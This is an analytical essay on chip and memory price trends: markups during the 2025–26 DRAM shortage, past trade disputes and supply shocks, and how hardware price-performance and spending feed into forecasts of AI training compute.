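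A newer study, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), similarly offers forecasts of known accuracy for the spread of any technology, provided that the technology follows an S-curve. A forecaster cannot be sure that a young technology will follow one. Even for solar power, which is already well established, the study's 90 per cent range for electricity supply in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

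### Why a random walk does not reveal the number of causes

A single process can produce permanent shocks, so finding them would not show that many economic forces make the trend. If one laboratory made all the advances in computing and each advance built on the last, the effects of its lucky and unlucky years would accumulate as a random walk.

Many independent processes give the same result as a single process. Suppose that four equal firms each follow a random walk with the same drift and a volatility of 0.30. An index that weights their log costs equally is also a random walk, and the variance formula for averages gives it a volatility of 0.30 × √(1/4) = 0.15. A single firm with the same drift and a volatility of 0.15 would produce a series with the same statistics. An analyst would need data for each firm to tell the two industries apart.

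McNerney and colleagues note that finance theory also predicts a random walk for the price of a traded commodity such as coal. If buyers could foresee a rise, they would buy early and push the price up at once, so only unexpected news would move it later. The random walk then comes from many traders responding to the same news. Buying early works less well for computer chips, which lose value as better ones appear.

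Finding a fixed trend line would not establish its cause either. The line might reflect some law of technological progress, as Kurzweil's account suggests, or result from hundreds of companies following the same schedule and catching up when they fall behind.

A price can also contain both kinds of shock. The logarithm of a price is the logarithm of the production cost plus the logarithm of the markup. A failed manufacturing process may raise the cost permanently, while a shortage raises the markup until new factories open. If permanent shocks have a standard deviation of 0.26 a year and temporary ones, each lasting a year, have a standard deviation of 0.13, the price series has a volatility of 0.32 and a θ of −0.17. The hard-disk series is similar, with a volatility of 0.32 and a θ of −0.15. But with only 20 years of data, the true θ could easily be zero, which would mean all of the shocks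 were permanent.

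## What have trade disputes, bankruptcies and shortages done to prices?

A chip's price is its production cost multiplied by the markup, so the price can rise while the cost falls. If the cost falls by 20 per cent and the markup doubles, the price rises by 60 per cent. Learning, research and planning mostly affect the cost, while trade disputes, bankruptcies and shortages mostly affect the markup, at least at first.

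### How scarcity raises the markup

Companies rarely publish their markups, but listed companies publish their gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. A gross margin of g corresponds to a markup of 1/(1 − g), so a margin of 50 per cent means the price is twice the production cost.

The gross margin of the American memory maker Micron rose from 44.7 to 86.8 per cent in a year, according to Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026). The other figures in the table are calculated from the company's revenue in its fourth financial quarter.

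| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.3 billion | $54.2 billion | 4.8-fold |
| Production cost of the goods sold | $6.3 billion | $7.2 billion | +14% |
| Markup | 1.8 | 7.6 | 4.2-fold |

Nearly all of the extra revenue came from the markup. Micron expects its shipments to grow by just over 20 per cent a year for the next two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (2026). If they grew by 20 per cent in the year to 2026, each bit of memory cost about 5 per cent less to make and sold for four times as much. These are accounting costs, which leave out research and spread the price of a factory over many years. They also combine DRAM with flash memory. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a fourfold change in one year.

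A markup can keep growing while factories are expanding quickly. Suppose that at a constant price buyers would want 40 per cent more memory every year, but factories can deliver only 25 per cent more. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of a factory accident, that a 3 per cent rise in price makes buyers cut their purchases by 1 per cent. The price then has to rise by a factor of (1.40/1.25)³, or about 40 per cent a year, to keep demand equal to supply. If production costs fall by 15 per cent a year, the markup grows by 65 per cent a year. Once growth in demand drops to 15 per cent, the price falls by 22 per cent a year.

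New factories take years to build, so high prices can last a long time. Memory makers have usually ended these periods by building too many factories. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which high prices lead to overinvestment, the resulting oversupply makes prices collapse, and manufacturers cut back until the next shortage.

### From the 1984 slump to the Thai floods

Before the slump of 1984–85, chip makers had added capacity as fast as they could for orders that mostly never came. Moore recalled in an interview that Tuomi quotes that prices "just collapsed". Intel dismissed a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories.

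Averaging over several years hides the collapse. In Grimm's index, memory prices fell slightly more slowly in 1980–85 than in the late 1970s, presumably because the boom before the slump had held them up. Performance also stalled at Intel, whose processors' speed ratings stopped rising for about three and a half years from 1982. A trend of 40 per cent a year would have tripled them in that time. Other companies' machines may still have raised the best available performance.

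American firms accused their Japanese competitors of dumping memory during the slump. In September 1986 the two governments reached an agreement under which the United States set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, based on each maker's production costs. Grimm's index had been falling by 37 per cent a year, but fell by only about 19 per cent a year in 1986–91. After six years at the slower rate, memory cost about 4.5 times as much as it would have at the old rate.

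The agreement probably caused only part of that gap. A price floor tied to production costs falls as those costs fall, so it can raise the level of prices but cannot slow their decline indefinitely. Markups were also recovering from the slump. The governments dropped the price floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991, but memory prices fell by only about 19 per cent a year from 1991 to 1996. Ten years after the agreement, prices had not returned to their earlier path.

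The two best-known bankruptcies in the memory industry followed periods of low prices. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in January 2009, and Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, in February 2012. The steep fall in the Bank of Korea's index of DRAM export prices continued after Qimonda's insolvency and ended only after 2011. By 2016, prices were twelve times as high as they would have been if they had kept falling at the earlier rate.

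Elpida's failure cannot explain most of that. Micron bought the company in 2013 and kept its factories running, so the only loss to buyers was a competitor that might have expanded.

Floods in Thailand in the autumn of 2011 stopped factories that made a large part of the world's hard disks and disk components, and world shipments of hard disks fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year. Retail prices of many common models roughly doubled within weeks. Production recovered during 2012, but prices stayed above their old level for well over a year. Two mergers in the same period left only three hard disk manufacturers.

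The flood also came when growth in disk density was slowing. At the pre-2010 rate of 30 per cent a year, technical progress could have offset a doubled markup in under three years, but at the later rate of 10 per cent this would take more than seven. If disk prices in 2014 were above the old trend line, the cause could have been the flood, the mergers or the slower technical progress, and a price series alone would not separate their effects.

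### Why AI memory made ordinary memory scarce

A silicon wafer yields far fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM, so the shift to HBM removes more memory from the market than it adds. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron says that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and that the ratio is rising with each generation. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will use 22 per cent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only 9 per cent of the bits. It estimates 30 and 13 per cent for the end of 2027.

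If a company with 100 wafers raises the number it uses for HBM from 22 to 30, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by a tenth. The eight wafers produce fewer bits as HBM than three wafers of ordinary DRAM would, so total output in bits falls by 6 per cent. With the same demand as in the example above, the price of ordinary DRAM would rise by more than a third. Real companies are also adding wafers and making denser chips, which offsets some of the loss.

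The profit advantage that drew production into HBM has since reversed. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) reported that in 2025 HBM3e, the newest generation then in wide use, sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory. Each bit of HBM3e took three times as much silicon, so a wafer of it brought in about a third more revenue. But memory makers set HBM prices once a year, while prices for ordinary DRAM change every quarter. TrendForce estimated that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 for server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM.

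HBM buyers therefore have to outbid buyers of ordinary memory for 2027 supply. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) says that HBM contract prices could rise by 70 to 140 per cent that year. Demand from AI raised ordinary memory prices, which are now raising the cost of AI chips.

The shortage spread to storage. Memory makers moved some flash production lines to DRAM because it was more profitable, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026), and flash prices rose too. The contract price of solid-state drives for data centres rose by about 35 per cent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected a further 235 per cent in 2026. That would bring prices to about 4.5 times their starting level in eighteen months.

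### A sixfold rise in five quarters

Large customers buy most of their memory under contracts, and TrendForce tracks the prices. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The later figures in the table are TrendForce's forecasts for each quarter. The second-quarter forecast comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*, the third from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and the fourth from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The last column compounds the midpoints of the ranges.

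| Quarter | Rise in contract prices | Level (third quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% | 148 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% | 284 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% | 456 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | 526 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | 592 |

TrendForce separately estimated that server DRAM prices would rise 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and about 270 per cent in 2026, which together would also multiply the price by about six. Engadget cites a JP Morgan forecast that prices would reach five times their 2024 level by the end of 2026.

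Specialists underestimated the rise in DRAM prices. TrendForce first forecast an increase of 8 to 13 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, then raised this to 18 to 23 per cent in late October, after the quarter had begun. The actual increase was more than twice the revised forecast. TrendForce also raised its forecast for the next quarter, from 55–60 to 90–95 per cent. Given the past drift and volatility of DRAM prices, a sixfold rise in five quarters is a shock of more than five standard deviations, so the historical record was a poor guide to how large a shock could be.

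Contract prices for ordinary memory overstate what customers paid on average. In the last quarter of 2025, the average selling price rose by about 40 per cent at Samsung, about 25 per cent at SK hynix and 17 per cent at Micron. HBM prices moved less, and Micron had settled its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals. Shipments grew slightly at the two Korean firms and shrank by about 4 per cent at Micron, so nearly all the extra revenue came from higher prices.

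TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) explains that long-term agreements later slowed price increases for several American cloud companies. PC and smartphone makers reached the limit of what they could pay, so their demand fell.

### One graphics card at three prices

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is a graphics card for workstations and servers. The New Indian Express reports that it cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $13,250 earlier in 2026, and that Nvidia's American online shop now lists it at $16,000. The last of these prices dates from August 2026. The card's performance did not change, so its performance per dollar is inversely proportional to its price:

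8,565/16,000 = 0.535

A dollar bought about 46 per cent less performance than it had 17 months earlier. If performance per dollar had grown by 40 per cent a year, a dollar would have bought 61 per cent more than at the earlier date. The buyer therefore got a third of the performance expected on that trend.

Higher memory prices seem to explain only part of the increase. A 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5 cost about $392 in shops in August 2026, compared with $110 to $140 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. That is roughly $8 more per gigabyte, or $800 for the card's 96 gigabytes, while the card's price rose by $7,435. Graphics memory is a different product, but even if its price per gigabyte rose five times as much, it would explain only about half of the card's increase. The rest has to come from other costs or a higher markup. Strong demand for the card is not an obvious reason, because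 TrendForce noted in July that the card had not created the expected demand for graphics memory.

This loss of value does not measure the frontier trend, because the RTX PRO 6000 was never the cheapest source of raw computing. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which launched at $1,999, uses the same chip design with somewhat fewer active cores and a third of the memory. People buy the more expensive card largely for its memory. New products also move the frontier, whatever happens to old ones. A successor at $16,000 would restore the value of March 2025 if it were 1.87 times as fast, and would reach the 40 per cent trend if three times as fast.

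Price-performance at the frontier can still worsen when all the products on it become more expensive, and this has started to happen. Contract manufacturers have told large customers that servers with Nvidia's AI chips will cost over 15 per cent more in many cases from early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*. The increases also cover Vera Rubin, the newest generation. If a new server did twice the work of its predecessor but cost 15 per cent more, price-performance would still improve by 74 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the price had not changed.

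Nvidia adds its own markup to costs that already include the memory makers' markups. Its gross margin is about 75 per cent, so a product that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. Suppose the price rises to $115. If Nvidia still charges four times its cost, its cost has risen by $3.75. If it passes on extra costs dollar for dollar, its cost has risen by $15 and its margin falls to about 65 per cent. The announced price alone does not show which case is closer to the truth. TrendForce says that high memory costs help Nvidia justify raising prices, which suggests that the increase may exceed the extra cost.

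In the same report, TrendForce forecasts that memory will account for 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, and that their total spending will grow by 50 per cent in 2027. That would leave about 9 per cent less money for processors, buildings and everything else in 2027 than in 2026. Cloud companies could respond by putting less memory into each system.

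### Retail, contract and rental prices

The size of the price rise depends a good deal on where in the chain someone measures it.

| Kind of price | Item | Rise | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Ordinary DRAM | about 490% | third quarter of 2025 to fourth quarter of 2026, partly forecast |
| Retail | 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit | 180–256% | year to August 2026 |
| List | RTX PRO 6000 | 87% | March 2025 to August 2026 |
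| Contract | Servers with Nvidia's AI chips | over 15% in many cases | from early 2027 |
| Rental | Graphics processors at Amazon Web Services | 20% | by August 2026 |

Memory is only one part of the cost of a server, and hardware is only one part of the cost of running a cloud service, so a rise in memory prices leads to a smaller percentage rise in server prices and a still smaller one in cloud prices.

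Retail prices react fastest and can mislead. In the spring of 2026, TrendForce reported that DDR5 kits had become much cheaper in shops in the United States, Europe and China. PC Gamer doubted the trend was so clear, because one 32-gigabyte kit had been moving between about $515 and $657 since February. Contract prices were holding firm, so TrendForce thought consumers had caused a short-term correction. The cheaper kits did not mean the shortage was over, and TrendForce later forecast further contract increases for the third and fourth quarters.

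Rental prices can lag behind the price of new processors because a cloud company owns processors that it bought at different times. If a quarter of its cards cost 87 per cent more than the others, its average cost per card rises by 22 per cent. The Indian provider CloudPe told The New Indian Express that it had bought much of its equipment before the surge, and that it expected GPU rental prices in India to rise by 15 to 20 per cent over the next 12 to 18 months. But a company with full data centres can also raise the rent on old processors because new ones have become expensive. Amazon's 20 per cent increase, mentioned in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026), could have either cause.

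### How long the rise may last

Memory makers expect the shortage to continue for years. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, predicts that supply will be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. The chairman of SK hynix, Chey Tae-won, says it will take at least four to five years to build enough wafer capacity, and production will stay 20 per cent behind demand until at least 2030. These companies know their order books better than outsiders do, but talk of lasting scarcity also helps them negotiate prices and sell shares.

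TrendForce expects an earlier end. UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* describes its main forecast, in which price increases shrink during 2027, prices are flat by the second half of that year, and they fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic forecast, server makers run down their stocks, smaller cloud companies cut their investment, and prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Jason Chen, the head of the PC maker Acer, thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheap Chinese memory arrives. A forecast date two years away deserves little confidence, given how badly the forecasts for single quarters did.

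Profits from the shortage will help pay to end it. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and expects long-run margins to settle above their past averages. If the markup had normally been 1.8 and settled at 2.5, memory with the same production cost would still be 39 per cent more expensive after the shortage than before it.

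When a high markup shrinks, prices can fall much faster than production costs. Suppose Micron's markup drops from 7.6 back to 1.8 over two years while its production cost per bit falls by 20 per cent a year. The price would fall by 85 per cent, or about 61 per cent a year. Someone who looked only at prices would conclude that memory technology was improving at a record rate, even though engineers had been improving it at the same rate throughout.

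### Tariffs and export controls

A tariff raises the price once, for the buyers who pay it, so it would change the slope of the trend only if it went up every year. If sellers pass on a 25 per cent tariff in full, price-performance drops by 20 per cent, equal to eight months of progress at 40 per cent a year.

Export controls can make a product unavailable without changing its listed price. If the best AI chip that a Chinese company may legally buy does a third as much work per dollar as the best one on sale in the United States, an index of American prices won't show the difference. Restricted chips also reach China through private resale, so reliable comparisons of what Chinese and other buyers pay are scarce. Price gaps between countries aren't always a result of controls. Engadget reports that some gaming cards cost about 41 per cent more in Japan than in the United States.

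Buyers in China and elsewhere faced the same memory shortage. At the start of 2026, cloud companies in China and North America were competing for the same limited supply of server DRAM, and TrendForce expected its price to rise by about 90 per cent in a quarter.

Controls on AI chips may make memory cheaper outside China. New American rules restrict the supply of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Foundries also need a licence to make advanced chips for Chinese designers. According to UDN, TrendForce thinks both rules could reduce demand for DRAM in Asia, because companies that get fewer AI chips need less memory. Chinese cloud companies had already reduced their demand for server DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026, and North American ones took most of what became available. Stricter controls are one assumption behind TrendForce's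 forecast that prices will fall in late 2027.

### How long a chart has to be to hide a shock

Kurzweil's claim that such events hardly show can be put to a numerical test. If prices rise by a factor of S and the trend has a slope of μ (in logarithms per year, ignoring the sign), the rise cancels

ln(S)/μ

years of progress. On a logarithmic chart, it takes up less than a tenth of the height once the chart covers ten times as many years. The next table assumes that the rise is permanent, which is the worst case.

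| Price rise | Assumed trend | Progress cancelled | Length of chart needed to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers, 15% | performance per dollar +40% a year | 5 months | 4 years |
| RTX PRO 6000, 87% | performance per dollar +40% a year | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| DRAM, sixfold | price −36% a year | 4.0 years | 40 years |
| DRAM, sixfold | price −19% a year | 8.5 years | 85 years |

Kurzweil is right about AI servers on any chart covering more than a few years, provided that price increases stay close to 15 per cent and new generations keep arriving. He is right about a particular card only over a couple of decades, which is longer than anyone will use it. He is wrong about memory at every time scale that matters to a buyer or an investor, and a sixfold price rise would remain visible on a chart covering several decades unless markups came down again.

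Kurzweil's chart of transistor prices, which fell by seven powers of ten from 1968 to 2002, covers the dumping dispute of the 1980s. If every transistor had been in a memory chip, the 4.5-fold gap that opened after the 1986 agreement would have taken up about 9 per cent of the chart's height. But the gap developed over six years while prices were still falling, so it would have appeared as a gentle bend, easy to miss on a line that drops so far.

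## What does this mean for forecasts of AI computing power?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models. Chips have improved much more slowly, and most of the growth came from developers spending more. How much the price-performance curve matters to a forecast therefore depends on how long developers can keep increasing their spending.

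### Spending times operations per dollar

The training compute C of a model is

C = S × P

where S is what the developer spends on the use of hardware and P is the number of operations it gets per dollar. P depends on what a chip costs and how hard and how long it works:

P = (peak operations per second × utilisation × working life in seconds)/price

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI puts its price in 2025 at $26,000. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) assumes that AI companies achieve 40 per cent of the peak speed. At that rate, a chip that works for four years does about 5 × 10²² operations, or 1.9 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then use up about $260 million worth of chips. Electricity, networking and buildings would add to the cost.

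If spending grows by a factor s each year and operations per dollar by a factor p, training compute grows by a factor c = s × p. The logarithms add up:

ln c = ln s + ln p

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and training compute fivefold, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold for compute. At the central estimates, spending must grow by 5/1.49, or 3.4-fold, a year, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5-fold for training costs. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance then accounts for a quarter of the growth in training compute and higher spending for the other three quarters.

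Developers can spend more by using more chips or using the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, for leading models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of the hardware by 1.41.

Training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, but they cannot keep lengthening at that rate. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would have to build their data centres faster.

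### What Cotra's forecast got right

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain. She then estimated when a developer could afford that many, based on spending, the price of an operation and algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. Her median date was about 2050.

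Cotra assumed that the price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years, so P would grow by 32 per cent a year. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had spent relatively little time on this part of the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that Cotra's assumptions about price and spending were close, as were those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model. Their main mistake was to expect algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about three. They expected hardware, spending and algorithms together to produce 3.6-fold growth a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic error accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

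According to the retrospective, Cotra's median now looks about twenty years too late. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about price-performance and still be far off about AI timelines. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the price-halving time.

Her forecast may also underestimate spending. She assumed that from 2025 the budget for the most expensive training run would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, her later budgets will be much too small.

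Later models kept much of her approach. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE estimate the required training compute in the same way, but add the effect of AI systems automating research. Faster research then improves software and hardware, so price-performance becomes partly an output of the models instead of an input.

### Which price-performance rate to use

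Epoch AI's newest estimate covers 24 AI chips from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. It measures performance in bit-operations, meaning a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip therefore scores no higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is a 49 per cent annual rise in performance per dollar, with a 90 per cent interval from 36 to 66 per cent.

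The data cover only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over the whole period it rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 40 per cent a year. A longer comparison supports the higher estimate of 49 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but does about 200 times the work. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years, which is also 49 per cent a year.

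Epoch AI's series leaves out the 2026 shortage. It uses only one price for nearly every chip, so it misses later price changes, and it excludes the price of the rest of the server. Markups also differ between buyers. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Google pays only its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If all buyers could get chips on Google's terms, price-performance would improve by as much as it normally does in more than two years, without any technical advance.

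Other periods and measures give quite different rates:

| Data | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Years to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1940–2014 (AI Impacts) | 56% | 10 |
| Computers, 2000–2014 (AI Impacts) | 77% | 8 |
| Cheapest single-precision hardware, 2011–2017 (AI Impacts) | 15–26% | 20–32 |
| 470 graphics processors, 2006–2021 (*Trends in GPU price-performance*) | 33% | 16 |
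| Graphics processors used for machine learning (*Trends in GPU price-performance*) | 40% | 14 |
| AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 12 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of measure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations and notes that AI training usually relies on faster, less precise ones. Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a particular program. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

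### The case for the century-long curve

The LessWrong post that extended Kurzweil's plot to 2023 argued against using recent rates at all, because a short record captures only one S-curve while the century-long record includes the whole succession. Its fitted curve had a shrinking doubling time, which was 0.93 years in 2023. According to the post, anyone who had used a plain exponential in the past hundred years would have been too pessimistic about the following decade.

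The AI Impacts figures contradict that last claim. Someone in 2011 who extrapolated a tenfold gain every four years would have been far too optimistic about the next six years. The curve has also overestimated gains since 2023. A doubling time of 0.93 years implies almost an eightfold gain between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold. Even a generous comparison, between the best chip at the end of 2025 and the average chip from outside Nvidia's main lines at the start of 2023, gives only a 4.6-fold gain.

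In the comments, the author defended the forecast by arguing that prices could fall quickly as demand grew, even if chip speeds improved more slowly. Large markets do bring economies of scale and attract competitors, but in 2025 and 2026 demand grew faster than manufacturing capacity, and prices rose. Lower markups would help buyers a great deal, but markups cannot keep falling for decades, because a firm cannot sell below cost indefinitely.

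Another commenter showed that measured performance depends heavily on which operations are counted. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card does about 82 trillion operations a second on its general-purpose units and, under favourable conditions, up to 1,321 trillion on its specialised matrix units. That 16-fold difference equals seven years of progress at 49 per cent a year. A chart that counted general-purpose operations for old cards and matrix operations for new ones would show an acceleration that buyers did not experience.

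Each choice of period assumes something different about the future. A forecast based on 2023–2025 assumes that the move to Blackwell was a typical change of generation and that markups will stay about the same. One based on the record since 2006 assumes that graphics processors or something similar will remain the best hardware. One based on the record since 1940 assumes that successor technologies will keep arriving about as often as before, while the faster-than-exponential curve requires each one to arrive sooner or improve faster than the last. As with the curves that Nagy and colleagues compared, a good fit to past data cannot show which assumptions will hold.

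The recent record is the most sensible starting point for forecasts of the next three or four years, because companies have already announced much of the hardware for that period. A forecast for 2050 has to allow for technologies that nobody sells yet, and a longer record at least includes some changes of technology.

### How long a 100-fold increase would take

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it becomes 100 times as large in ln(100)/ln(5) = 2.9 years. We can see what each input contributes by holding one fixed while the other keeps growing.

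Dean's forecast assumes that performance per unit of chip area improves 1.35-fold a year. His estimates of the full cost of one H100's worth of computing fall at the same rate, from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. The table compares this rate with Epoch AI's newer figure.

| Scenario | Price-performance grows 1.35-fold | Price-performance grows 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
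| Price-performance is flat, spending grows as before | 3.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Spending is flat, price-performance grows as before | 15 years | 12 years |

If chips stopped getting cheaper tomorrow but developers kept raising their spending at the same rate, a 100-fold increase in AI computing power would arrive less than a year later than otherwise. If spending stopped growing but chips kept getting cheaper, the same increase would take about four times as long as it would with both trends continuing. That time ranges from 9 to 15 years across Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for price-performance.

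Spending cannot grow like this for long. At 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years and over $22 trillion in eight, which is most of the yearly output of the United States. Once spending slows, the hardware rate matters much more:

| Yearly growth in spending | Share of growth from hardware at 49% a year | 100-fold increase if hardware improves 49% a year | 100-fold increase if hardware improves 21% a year |
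|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 25% | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 2-fold | 37% | 4.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 20% | 69% | 7.9 years | 12.3 years |
| 3% | 93% | 10.8 years | 20.9 years |

The 21 per cent rate is the PassMark trend that AI Impacts found in 2017. Using it instead of Epoch AI's rate changes the forecast by about five months if spending is growing rapidly, but by ten years if budgets grow only as fast as the economy.

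Across the industry, the balance has already shifted for at least one year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars.

| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
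| Computing power sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Better price-performance contributed more than half of the growth in 2025. That was the year of the Blackwell generation, so its share is unlikely to be that large every year.

The largest training runs are also growing faster than the industry. Computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about fivefold a year for training compute. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the industry's new capacity would rise 32-fold in five years, for example from 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Growth in the largest runs therefore has to slow, even if spending and hardware continue on trend, unless developers keep taking capacity from other uses.

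### When factories set the pace

When chips are scarce, bigger budgets push up prices, so spending and price-performance are not independent.

Dean therefore started from how much factories could produce. He expected performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold. To estimate the growth in area, he assumed that capacity for advanced packaging (joining processors and memory) and for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would double each year, then lowered the estimate because newer designs are harder to make. Together, the two rates imply that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year.

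Suppose that the computing power factories produce grows 2.23-fold in a year, however much buyers spend. If buyers spend 1.65 times as much as the year before, price-performance rises by 35 per cent. If they spend 2.5 times as much, it falls by 11 per cent, even though the chips have improved by the same amount. A forecaster who combined the 2.5-fold growth in spending with the old 35 per cent trend would expect computing power to grow 3.4-fold, about 50 per cent more than the factories could deliver.

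Dean correctly predicted that packaging and HBM would limit production in 2025, Epoch AI found, but he underestimated how much the industry would produce. He expected computing power equal to 11 million H100s that year, whereas Epoch AI's sales figures imply about 15.6 million, 42 per cent more. For 2024, both sources give about 5 million.

He also expected wafer supply to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar slowdown, mainly because of extreme ultraviolet lithography, with growth in the world's AI computing power dropping from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. A 100-fold increase takes about six years at 2.2-fold a year and about 21 years at 1.25-fold.

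Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic and argues that the main trends can probably continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, which would reduce demand for chips rather than supply, among the most credible reasons they might not. In August 2025 the market-research firm Omdia forecast that yearly sales of AI chips for data centres would grow from $207 billion in 2025 to only $286 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 already amounted to a yearly rate of $240 billion. Omdia's forecast of a plateau looks premature, but it usefully illustrates the flat-spending case.

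Slower growth in computing power might slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In this model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of task length. For example, if compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, task length would double every eight months instead of every four. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up software research enough to make up for the slower growth in compute.

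### A few buyers and one main chip designer

By the 1990s millions of households and offices were buying computers, so no single customer could affect the market much. Demand for AI hardware comes from far fewer buyers. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of the four largest (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) at about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. That total also includes buildings and equipment used for other purposes.

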